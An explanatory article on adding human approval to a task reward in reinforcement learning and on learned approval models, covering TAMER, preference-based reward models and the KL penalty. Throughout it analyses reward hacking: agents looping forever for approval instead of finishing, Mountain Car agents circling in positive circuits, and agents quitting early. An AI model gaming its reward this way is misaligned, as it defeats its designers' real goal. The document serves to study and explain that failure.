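# Adding human feedback to a task reward, and replacing the human with a learned model of approval

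## What are the two rewards, and how are they combined?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. After the agent acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result, and it shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings higher rewards. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, such as a point for each line cleared in a game or a penalty for each second a robot spends on a job. This is the task reward, R. A person watching the agent can also give a reward, the human reward, H, by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built agents that learn from H alone or from H and R together. Chatbot developers use a later form of this idea when they train language models on the output of a program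 that predicts which answers people will prefer.

### States, actions and returns

Suppose a household robot has to put a dirty plate in the dishwasher. The state is everything about the situation that matters for the robot's next decision, which here means where the robot is, whether it holds the plate, and whether the dishwasher door is open. An action is a move available in that state, such as driving to the dishwasher or setting the plate down. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. The programmer gives the robot 10 points when the plate goes into the rack and none at any other time.

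Later rewards usually count for less, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, says how much less. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, after discounting:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Let γ be 0.9. A robot that already holds the plate needs three actions (drive over, open the door, load the plate), so its return is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it first sets the plate down, it must pick the plate up again and can load it only on the fifth action, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. These returns are action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many learning algorithms estimate Q from experience and mostly pick the action with the highest estimate. With γ at 0, both actions would have a value of 0, since neither brings an immediate reward.

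A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards and a discount factor, which is why R is commonly called the "MDP reward".

### Poor but flawless, rich but flawed

The two rewards have roughly opposite faults. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) illustrates the task reward, R, with chess: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every move that does not end the game. This reward is sparse, because almost every move earns 0 whether it is good or bad. It is also delayed, so a blunder on move 12 may go unpunished until checkmate on move 40, and the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier moves were to blame. Yet the signal is "flawless by definition", because R and the rules of the game determine which policies are best.

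Feedback from a human trainer is nearly the opposite. Someone watching the plate robot knows where a move is likely to lead and can approve as soon as the robot turns towards the dishwasher, long before it earns any points. Even if presses are rare, each one separates behaviour the trainer likes from behaviour they dislike. But people make mistakes, set low standards and get bored, and all of this affects the feedback the agent receives.

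The task reward R is "flawless" in the sense that it defines the MDP's goal exactly, but that goal may not be what the programmer wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases where the two differed, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

### Three arrangements

Designers have combined the two rewards in three ways. The approval weight, w, sets how much one unit of human reward counts relative to one unit of task reward. The approval model, Ĥ ("H-hat"), is a learned function that predicts the reward the person would have given.

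| Arrangement | Reward the agent trains on | Where the person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Live sum | R + wH | Gives feedback while the agent learns |
| Modelled sum | R + wĤ | Supplies the data for Ĥ; R still defines the goal |
| Replacement | Ĥ, sometimes with R beside it | Supplies the data for Ĥ, which now defines the goal in whole or in part |

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied people teaching a live-sum agent called Sophie, a simulated robot in a computer game that has to learn to bake a cake. Their earlier paper, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2005), describes the set-up and a first study with 18 players. A player drags the mouse up to approve or down to disapprove, at any moment and with any strength from −1 to 1, and the game does not pause. The program subtracts 0.04 for every state short of the goal and 1 for a disaster, such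 as putting the eggs in the oven, which also ends the attempt. As Knox and Stone describe it, the agent's reward at each step is the human reward plus the task reward, so w is 1. One full-strength approval therefore offsets the penalties for 25 steps or for one disaster. These ratios depend on the range of the mouse control, the size of the penalties, and w.

Adding live human feedback, H, to the task reward, R, requires a person to keep giving feedback. When the player stops, H falls to zero and the agent goes on learning from R alone. Large systems would need too much human attention for this arrangement to work. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that some agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could rate. An approval model avoids this problem because it can score every state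 and action once it has learned from a sample of them.

The modelled sum keeps R and adds the model's predictions. In 2010 Knox and Stone took models fitted in earlier training sessions and tried eight ways of using them alongside a task reward. The plainest was

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + w\,\hat H(s,a).$$

Knox and Stone tested their methods on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb out. R was −1 per time step, and Ĥ ranged from −1 to 1. They multiplied w by 0.98 after every attempt so that approval would guide early learning, but R alone would eventually determine which policies are best. About 13 per cent of w is left after 100 attempts, and almost none after 500. Some of the other methods left the reward unchanged and used Ĥ only to influence the choice of action.

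Under replacement, the approval model defines success. A task reward may be kept alongside it, typically to cover what a program can check, or dropped entirely. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents only on reward from the model, and used the game score or robotics reward only to grade them. Replacement is also the core of what researchers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to systems in which a reward model is the only source of information about the objective, which excludes work that uses human feedback to supplement a given reward. Much of the RLHF literature is therefore about replacement, and its results do not carry over to the two sums without further argument.

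### Fitting the model to button presses

The simplest way to get an approval model is to treat each press as a label and fit a function to the labels by regression. TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", works like this. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the procedure as a loop that runs once per time step:

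1. Add up the presses since the previous step and call the total h.
2. If h is not zero, compute the error, h minus the model's prediction for what the agent just did, and adjust the model to shrink that error.
3. Look at the new state, predict the human reward for each available action, and take the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for "drive to the dishwasher" and the trainer presses +1, so the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.1 and a single feature of value 1 describing the action, the prediction rises by 0.08 to 0.28. If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because silence may only mean that the trainer has looked away or left satisfied. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues that instead counts the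 absence of a press as a reward of zero.

Timing complicates step 2. In Tetris the agent made less than one move per second, and trainers could rate each move. In Mountain Car it acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to react to one action before the next. Knox and Stone assumed that each press targets a single recent action, and gave every candidate a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the target:

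$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here f is the probability density of the trainer's delay, and the integral runs over the time during which action i was under way, measured backwards from the press. For Mountain Car they treated the delay as uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. A 0.15-second action that lay wholly inside that window got 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 per cent, of the credit.

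TAMER uses no task reward. It chooses the action it predicts will get the most immediate approval, without adding up future approval, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects before pressing the key. Zhang and colleagues therefore class TAMER among the methods that interpret feedback as a value, close to Q, rather than as a reward for the present step.

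The Tetris results fit the view that human feedback is informative but flawed. Nine people trained agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Two policy-search programs that Knox and Stone took from other publications had learned nothing after a hundred games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. The agent's simple linear model, and not only the trainers, may well have contributed to this gap. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better.

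### Fitting the model to comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent at work. The contractor picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare. To turn choices into a reward function, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Let S₁ and S₂ be the total rewards that the approval model gives to the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

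$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}.$$

If S₁ is 2 and S₂ is 1, the probability that the person picks clip 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. Fitting means choosing the model that makes the recorded choices most probable. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, which here is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. A surprising choice therefore changes the model more than an expected one. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with rating points in place of rewards. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71.

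The formula uses only the difference S₁ − S₂, so adding 5 to both totals leaves every prediction unchanged, and the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on it. That works when Ĥ is the only reward. When a designer adds Ĥ to a task reward, the units matter, and the designer has to choose how many points of R one unit of Ĥ is worth by setting w, because the comparisons don't provide that information.

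The method saves a great deal of human time. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with real people needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. The agent kept training while people made comparisons and the model was refitted, so the model kept receiving judgements on the agent's latest behaviour.

### Language models and the KL penalty

For a language model the state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds the next word or piece of a word. People compare whole answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, where each answer gets a single score in place of the clip total. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Usually they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For a prompt x and an answer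 y, the quantity to maximise is

$$\hat H(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. (β is separate from the approval weight w, although some authors use the same letter for both.) Averaged over the answers that π produces, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart they are, which gives the KL penalty its name. It is zero when the two models are identical.

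The best policy for this objective makes each answer's probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(Ĥ(x,y)/β). If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.14 higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about four. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and as β shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top-scoring answers. Developers want to keep the model near its starting point because the reward model learned from ordinary answers, so its scores are least reliable on text unlike anything people compared. But the penalty is the same for a move towards better answers as for an equally large move towards answers that merely score well.

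## What does the agent optimise once human reward is added?

An agent that trains on R + wH looks for the policy with the highest total return, which may not be the best policy for the task. Approval can change which policy has the highest total even when the person approves of every action equally. This follows from adding the two rewards, so it would happen even with a perfectly consistent person or a perfectly accurate approval model.

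### Values add, best policies do not

Take any policy π and let the agent follow it without learning anything further. Write V with a subscript for the expected return under one reward. Since the return is a discounted sum, the task terms and the approval terms separate:

$$V^{\pi}_{R+wH} = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (R_t + wH_t)\Big] = V^{\pi}_{R} + w\,V^{\pi}_{H}.$$

Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) wrote out this step for task reward plus predicted approval in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*. They describe the agent as learning a separate action value for each signal, with Q equal to the sum of the two. The split holds for any w and in environments with chance events, provided both rewards share a discount factor and H depends only on the state and the action. The second condition fails if the trainer's feedback changes over time, for example because the trainer gets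 bored.

But training searches over policies, and the best achievable values, marked with a star, don't add up in the same way. For any w of zero or more,

$$V^{*}_{R+wH} \le V^{*}_{R} + w\,V^{*}_{H}.$$

The policy that maximises the sum of task reward and approval can't earn more task reward than the best task policy, or more approval than the best approval policy. Its total is therefore at most the sum of those two maxima, and equals it only if a single policy achieves both. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) gives the same bound for action values and for any number of rewards with non-negative weights.

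Adding a second reward can leave the best policies unchanged. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this, for any bonus weight, in a task where an agent has to reproduce a sequence of symbols from memory and also receives an exploration bonus. The bonus is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed so far. Getting more symbols right can only increase the total bonus, so reproducing the whole sequence is best for both the task reward and the bonus. With sparse rewards, the proof also requires a discount factor close to 1. A person's approval is not guaranteed to agree with the task in this way.

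### Finish or circle

Suppose the plate robot is at the open dishwasher, holding the plate. It can load the plate, which earns a task reward of 10 and ends the episode, or drive a lap of the kitchen, which earns no task reward and brings it back to the same spot. The person watching likes the robot and gives approval h for either action.

Loading at once is worth 10 + wh. Circling for ever is worth wh + γwh + γ²wh + …, which adds up to wh/(1 − γ). Circling is therefore better when

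$$\frac{w\,h\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 10.$$

The left-hand side is the approval that the robot gives up by finishing, converted into points. With h = 1 and γ = 0.95, circling gives the higher return once w is above 0.53. The threshold is 1.11 with γ = 0.9 and only 0.10 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0, the left-hand side is zero, so the robot loads the plate whatever the value of w.

The robot could also drive n laps and then load the plate. That is worth

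$$\frac{wh}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{n}\Big(10 - \frac{wh\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

If the bracket is positive, every lap shrinks a gain, and the robot should finish at once. If it is negative, every lap shrinks a loss, and the robot should never finish. No weight makes a few laps strictly better than both extremes. With γ = 0.95 and h = 1, the returns are:

| Policy | Task return | Approval return | Sum at w = 0.4 | Sum at w = 0.6 |
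|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load at once | 10 | 1 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Ten laps, then load | 6.0 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Circle for ever | 0 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

At w = 1, the best task return is 10 and the best approval return is 20, but no policy achieves both. The highest total return is 20, which the agent gets by keeping the plate in the gripper.

This gap matters when two agents are trained separately and their action values are then added. The task agent's value for a lap is 9.5, which assumes that the robot loads the plate on the next step. The approval agent's value for the same lap is 20, which assumes that the robot circles for ever. The robot can't do both, but the combined value favours the lap once 9.5 + 20w exceeds 10 + w, at a weight of about 0.03. The lap is actually the worse choice until w reaches 0.53. Adamczyk and colleagues study policies that choose actions from combined values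 of this kind, and derive an upper bound on how much return such policies can lose.

The example also shows that behaviour can change abruptly. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable value is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights, so its graph is made of straight pieces that get steeper as a weight rises. For the robot, the function is the larger of 10 + w and 20w. The slope of each piece is the approval return of the policy that is best there, and it jumps from 1 to 20 at the threshold. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.5 doesn't change the best policy, but raising it from 0.52 to 0.53 cuts the task return from 10 to 0. A designer who has seen no harm at several weights therefore can't conclude that a slightly larger one is safe.

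### The approval weight is an exchange rate

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a weight as how much one unit of value on a given objective contributes to the total. Its example is a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the prices per kilo. In R + wH, w is how much task reward one unit of approval is worth. At γ = 0.95, circling forever earns the robot 19 more units of discounted approval than loading does, but 10 fewer points of task reward. Circling therefore gives the higher total when w is above 10/19, or about 0.53.

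The effect of w depends on the scales of the task reward and the human feedback. If a new interface records presses from −10 to 10 where the old one used −1 to 1, each press counts for ten times as much unless the designer divides w by 10. If the programmer raises the reward for loading the plate to 100, the threshold rises to 5.3. Multiplying both signals by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best. A weight that worked in one experiment is therefore a poor guide for another with a different task reward, feedback scale or discount factor.

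The value of w above which circling beats loading also depends on episode length. If there is no discounting and a timer stops the robot after T steps, a robot that always circles earns wT and one that always loads earns 10 + w, so circling wins when w exceeds 10/(T − 1). That threshold is 0.5 for an episode of 21 steps and 0.1 for one of 101. A robot that can see the timer can do better than either fixed rule by circling until the last step and then loading the plate, which earns all the approval and the 10 points. Without discounting, waiting does not reduce the 10 points, so this policy beats loading at once for every positive w.

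Mountain Car could have the same problem. In their 2011 experiments, Knox and colleagues gave the car a reward of −1 per step, used a discount factor of 1, and added predicted approval to the reward with a weight of up to 10. If that weight stayed at 10, any behaviour with predicted approval above 0.1 per step would more than offset the time penalty, and a car that never left the valley could collect reward without limit. The researchers made the weight shrink when feedback stopped. They took its maximum from earlier trials, in which Knox and Stone had tested powers of ten and reported results for the best value.

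Trial and error is a reasonable way to find a weight when a trusted task score can grade the results. Without one, someone has to decide how much approval is worth. Roijers and colleagues point out that setting weights in advance requires judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They describe methods that compute a set of policies, including a best one for every possible weight, and let the user choose from it. For the robot, the set needs only two policies, loading at once and circling for ever. Almost anyone could choose between these two behaviours, even though few people could say whether approval is worth 0.4 or 0.6 of a point.

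### Where zero lies

So far the person has approved of both actions equally. If they instead prefer loading, and give 1 for it and 0 for a lap, the robot loads the plate at every weight. Adding 1 to both, so that loading gets 2 and a lap gets 1, leaves the person's preference for loading as strong as before. But with γ = 0.95, loading is now worth 10 + 2w and circling is worth 20w, so the robot circles at weights above 0.56.

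The added constant counts once if the robot finishes and adds up to 20 if it never does. If every episode lasted equally long, the constant would add the same amount to every policy's return and leave their ranking unchanged. When the agent can affect the length of an episode, a generous trainer gives it a reason to prolong it, and trainers tend to give more approval than disapproval.

A harsh trainer creates the opposite incentive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) examines agents whose reward comes from a classifier that rates how closely their behaviour resembles an expert's. If the reward is always positive, agents avoid ending the episode, and if it is always negative, they end it as soon as they can. The paper attributes both biases to the fact that the state after the episode ends is implicitly given a reward of 0. In its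 experiments, an agent with an always-negative reward failed to learn a task that had several ways to end.

An approval model fitted to comparisons contains an arbitrary constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) warns that when tasks vary in length, this constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. It suggests that this may partly explain why many researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, have made all episodes the same length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that if people's choices depend only on the summed reward in each clip, and episodes from the same state can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons may fail to identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies.

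One remedy in the 2023 paper is to treat a finished episode as if it continued for ever in a final state that earns 0 per step, and to include such steps when fitting the model. This sets the constant, but it also assumes that the person's approval counts as zero after the episode ends. Someone who wanted the plate in the dishwasher may still be pleased an hour later. If that satisfaction were worth h per step, loading would be worth 10 + wh/(1 − γ) and would beat circling at every weight. The robot circles for ever only because the sum leaves that satisfaction out.

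Silence during an episode raises a similar problem. A trainer who only scolds is silent when satisfied, but one who only praises is silent when unimpressed. If human feedback is added to the task reward during the episode, silence counts as 0 in both cases, which is the best score a trainer who only scolds can give and the worst score a trainer who only praises can give.

The treatment of silence can decide which policy is best. Suppose the person presses +1 after one action in five, at random, and does nothing after the rest. If the presses are added live to the task reward, approval averages 0.2 per step, and with γ = 0.95 the robot circles only if w is above 2.63. An approval model that learns only from presses, as TAMER's did, would predict 1 for every step, which would bring the threshold back down to 0.53. At a weight of 1, the robot with live feedback therefore loads the plate, while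 the robot with the model circles forever.

### Compromises that no weight selects

A designer who knew exactly how to convert approval into points could still fail to get a sensible compromise out of a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues adapt a small case from a 1982 paper by White. There is one state with three actions, and each action brings a pair of rewards, (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). Read the first number as task reward and the second as approval. Someone who wants a bit of each might well choose the third action. The scores per step are:

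| Action | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The compromise scores 1 + w, so it beats (3, 0) only if w is above 2, and beats (0, 3) only if w is below 0.5. No weight satisfies both conditions. If the compromise's rewards were (2, 2), it would be the best action for every weight between 0.5 and 2.

A graph with task return on one axis and approval return on the other shows the difference. Each policy is a point, and the convex hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line in from the top right, at an angle set by w, until it touches a point. The line can touch (2, 2), which lies beyond the segment between the other two points, but it can never reach (1, 1), which lies behind that segment. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) gives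 a general proof that no weights can select a point off the hull. Its application is a scheduler for drones that process computing jobs, where all-or-nothing choices about where to run a job, together with an irregular power curve, make the set of attainable returns non-convex.

Maximising a sum with positive weights guarantees Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) restates this classical result. The guarantee is weak, since even circling for ever is Pareto optimal, because no other policy collects as much approval.

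A serious objection to the claim that weighted sums miss good compromises is that an agent can mix actions. In White's case, an agent that alternates between the first two actions averages about 1.5 on each goal, which is better than the third action's (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, its returns are 15.8 and 14.2, against 10 and 10 for always taking the third action. More generally, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that once policies may choose actions at random, the set of attainable returns is convex, and every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some choice of weights.

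This helps less in practice than it might seem to. Lu and his co-authors add that for almost every weight, the best policy is a deterministic one at a corner. A mixed policy is best only at an exact weight, where it ties with everything else on the same edge. For example, the robot's policy of driving ten laps and then loading the plate is among the best only when w is exactly 10/19, and there it ties with every other number of laps. Even a designer who hit that weight could not control which of the tied policies training produced.

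Mixing can also be unacceptable in itself. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where choosing a patient's care by coin flip may be inappropriate. If each run neglects one of the goals, a good average across runs is little help to a person who wants every run to go tolerably well.

Other ways of combining the signals can reach the missing points. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for resource-allocation problems, found weighted sums ineffective for this kind of front and got its most robust results with a smoothed form of the Tchebycheff rule. The basic rule picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. If the ideal point in White's case is (3, 3) and both goals count equally, the largest shortfall is 3 for each of the first two actions and 2 for the compromise, so the rule picks the compromise.

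Tchebycheff scores don't add up across steps. Suppose an agent earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next, without discounting. Its total of (3, 3) is ideal and gets a Tchebycheff score of 0. If the agent scores each step separately and adds the results, it gets about −3 (in the version that Roijers and colleagues use, with weights of one half). Standard reinforcement learning depends on adding up rewards step by step, so Tchebycheff scoring needs different algorithms. It also needs an ideal point, which the agent usually doesn't know and has to estimate as it learns.

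### When the changed optimum is the right one

The best policy for R alone may not be the one people want. The robot that has picked up the plate needs three actions to load it, for a return of 8.1 with γ = 0.9. Suppose this direct route passes close to a child, and a detour takes two more steps, for a return of 6.6. R, the programmer's reward, does not account for the child. If the person gives −1 on the first step of the direct route and nothing for the detour, the direct route is worth 8.1 − w, and the detour is better once w is above about 1.5. Human reward changes the optimum here, as it did with the laps, but this time the designer should welcome the change.

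Making the influence of approval fade, as Knox and Stone did, suits a task reward that covers everything the person cares about. In Mountain Car, for example, everyone agrees that the car should get up the hill quickly. Fading doesn't suit a reward that leaves out part of the goal. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that makes a transport system more efficient but blocks a beautiful view, a loss that its designer may be unable to put a number on. A person's disapproval is one way to include such a loss in the agent's reward.

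A designer who relies on human reward for this purpose can't phase it out. Suppose w starts at 5 and shrinks by 2 per cent after every attempt, the rate that Knox and Stone used. After 59 attempts, w has fallen below 1.54, and the direct route past the child is the best policy again. Methods that provably leave the best policies unchanged, such as potential-based shaping, can't make this correction.

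Even when a task reward is incomplete, not every change to it is an improvement. In the child example, the disapproval depends on what the programmer left out, and the robot can avoid the disapproval by taking the detour. In the lap example, the approval is the same for both actions, and the robot collects more of it by not finishing. The designer can't tell these cases apart from the size of w. They have to look at the whole behaviour that maximises the new sum, and ask the person whether they would rather have that robot or the old one.

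## Does human approval behave like a reward?

The calculations about laps of the kitchen treated human approval as an ordinary reward, which rates the action the agent has just taken and is always the same for the same action in the same state. Since 2006, researchers have tested that assumption by watching people train agents, and have found that real feedback differs from such a reward. People use the reward button to suggest what the agent should do next, they praise more than they scold, and they judge an action partly by the agent's earlier behavior.

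### Praise for the next move

Thomaz and Breazeal studied Sophie, the simulated cake-baking robot, to find out what people try to communicate with a reward. Their 18 players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end. Players could send only positive or negative messages, which the rules described as feedback, and could not give instructions. A player could click on an object to make a message about that object. The learning algorithm ignored the click and treated every message as a reward for the whole situation, so the researchers could record what players meant without changing what Sophie learned.

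If these messages were feedback, they should have been about the object that Sophie had just used, but for eight players, fewer than half were. Praise for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf is a clearer test, because leaving it there empty is not a step in the recipe, so the praise can't be for progress. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such praise while Sophie was facing the shelf, presumably to mean "use this next", but the algorithm credited it to whatever Sophie had done last.

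All but one of the players still taught Sophie the task, so misdirected praise doesn't necessarily ruin training. But because of it, some of the numbers in H are for actions the agent has not taken yet.

Players gave feedback more often over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected them to give less as they got used to the job. By the third quarter, many were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, players said they gave more once they realised that it was helping. By contrast, most of the people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris stopped giving feedback after a few games. When live feedback is added to the task reward, either trend changes the balance between the two, even if w stays fixed.

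### Praise outweighs scolding

On average, 69.8 per cent of a Sophie player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still performing badly, so its progress doesn't explain the pattern. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that people may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a pupil. Another possibility is that players stopped giving negative rewards because these had no visible effect.

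Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more positive than negative reward.

A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that earns more praise than scolding each time round. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards a goal and −0.5 for every step away from it. An agent one step from the goal gets 1 for finishing, and then the episode ends. If it steps back and forth for ever instead, its return is

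$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

That is 0.4 with γ = 0.7 but 24.6 with γ = 0.99, and turning back becomes the better choice once γ is above 0.82. Scolding each backward step at full strength would remove the incentive, but a trainer would have to do this for every possible loop. With γ = 1, repeating a loop with positive total reward earns an unlimited amount, which no bonus for finishing can outweigh.

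Knox and Stone tested this on approval models from the 19 Mountain Car trainers. For each model and each of 15 discount factors (γ), an agent made 4,000 attempts to maximise predicted approval, with a limit of 400 steps per attempt. All 19 agents ended up with the worst possible task score with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. Many of them had driven well at first before getting worse. Every model's agent collected more predicted approval with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, so the learning algorithm was succeeding at its objective. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were going round in a loop.

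These trainers had taught agents that looked only at the present step, and they might have taught a far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which the agent used the same discount factor during training. They recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1, and the session ended after five successes or 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 at each of five discount factors.

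Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was large (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Some trainers adapted, since all those at γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most of those at 0.99 and above gave mostly negative reward. One trainer at 0.9 said that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 finished approval models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who had given mostly negative reward. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any of the others.

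Earlier projects had mostly avoided the problem by using low discount factors, apparently without recognising the pattern. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13 per cent of its value.

### When the goal leads back to the start

In a continuing task, the agent returns to the start when it reaches the goal and continues to receive rewards. If the agent in the example above keeps walking the route, it now gets 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is 100, far more than the 24.6 for stepping back and forth. Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes which policy is best, because the task never ends and no policy can change its length.

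*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers. The penalty for far-sightedness disappeared at every discount factor below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, though not by a significant margin. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) had first reported the result, which it described as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent on live human reward.

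Far-sighted agents seemed to learn where the goal was as well as which moves the trainer liked. After training, the researchers blocked the best route two cells from the goal. Of the successfully trained agents, 9 of 19 with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower discount factor. Short-sightedness is a drawback here because an agent that considers only the next press depends on the trainer to have judged every situation it meets.

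The continuing version worked well when the agent could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. Larger problems have too many states for that, and most algorithms mainly update states near the agent. With such an algorithm, the median time to the first success rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that positive reward is again the cause. All values start at zero, so places where the agent has been praised look better than places it has never seen, and it stays near them. In Mountain Car, making the task continuing improved results at every discount factor of 0.3 or higher, but performance was still especially poor above 0.9.

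Another experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was, and entering it counted as failure. All the agents used γ = 0.99. When episodes ended at the pit or the goal, agents with the weaker planning method were more likely than those with the thorough one to reach the goal at least ten times in training (p = 0.04). This was probably because the weaker planner was worse at finding positive circuits. Designers can't simply make all feedback negative, because an agent would then lose the fewest points by going straight into the pit.

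Knox and Stone recommend that an agent learning from human reward either be short-sighted or treat its task as continuing. They favour short-sightedness for current applications, and a later section discusses it as a safety measure. They caution that other interfaces, instructions or algorithms might give different results.

### Teaching as communication

The positivity results could mean that people give rewards in the ordinary sense and are just careless about loops. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), tested a different explanation, in which people use feedback to comment on actions and expect the learner to take it that way. They compared two models of the learner that a teacher might have in mind. If f(s, a) is the feedback for an action and s′ is the state that follows, the two learners choose

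$$\text{reward-maximising: } \arg\max_a \big[f(s,a) + \gamma V_f(s')\big] \qquad \text{action-feedback: } \arg\max_a f(s,a),$$

where V_f is the most discounted feedback the learner can collect from then on. With γ = 0 the two rules are the same. With a high γ they differ if the feedback contains a positive circuit. Someone who expects a reward-maximising learner should avoid creating one, whereas someone who expects an action-feedback learner has no reason to worry about it.

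In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online helped train virtual dogs to reach a house by staying on a path and keeping out of the garden. Each of 24 trials showed a different dog making a single move. Participants responded on a continuous scale from a mild shock (−1), through doing nothing, to a few treats (1). The researchers added up each participant's feedback for a six-step loop that follows the path and returns through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

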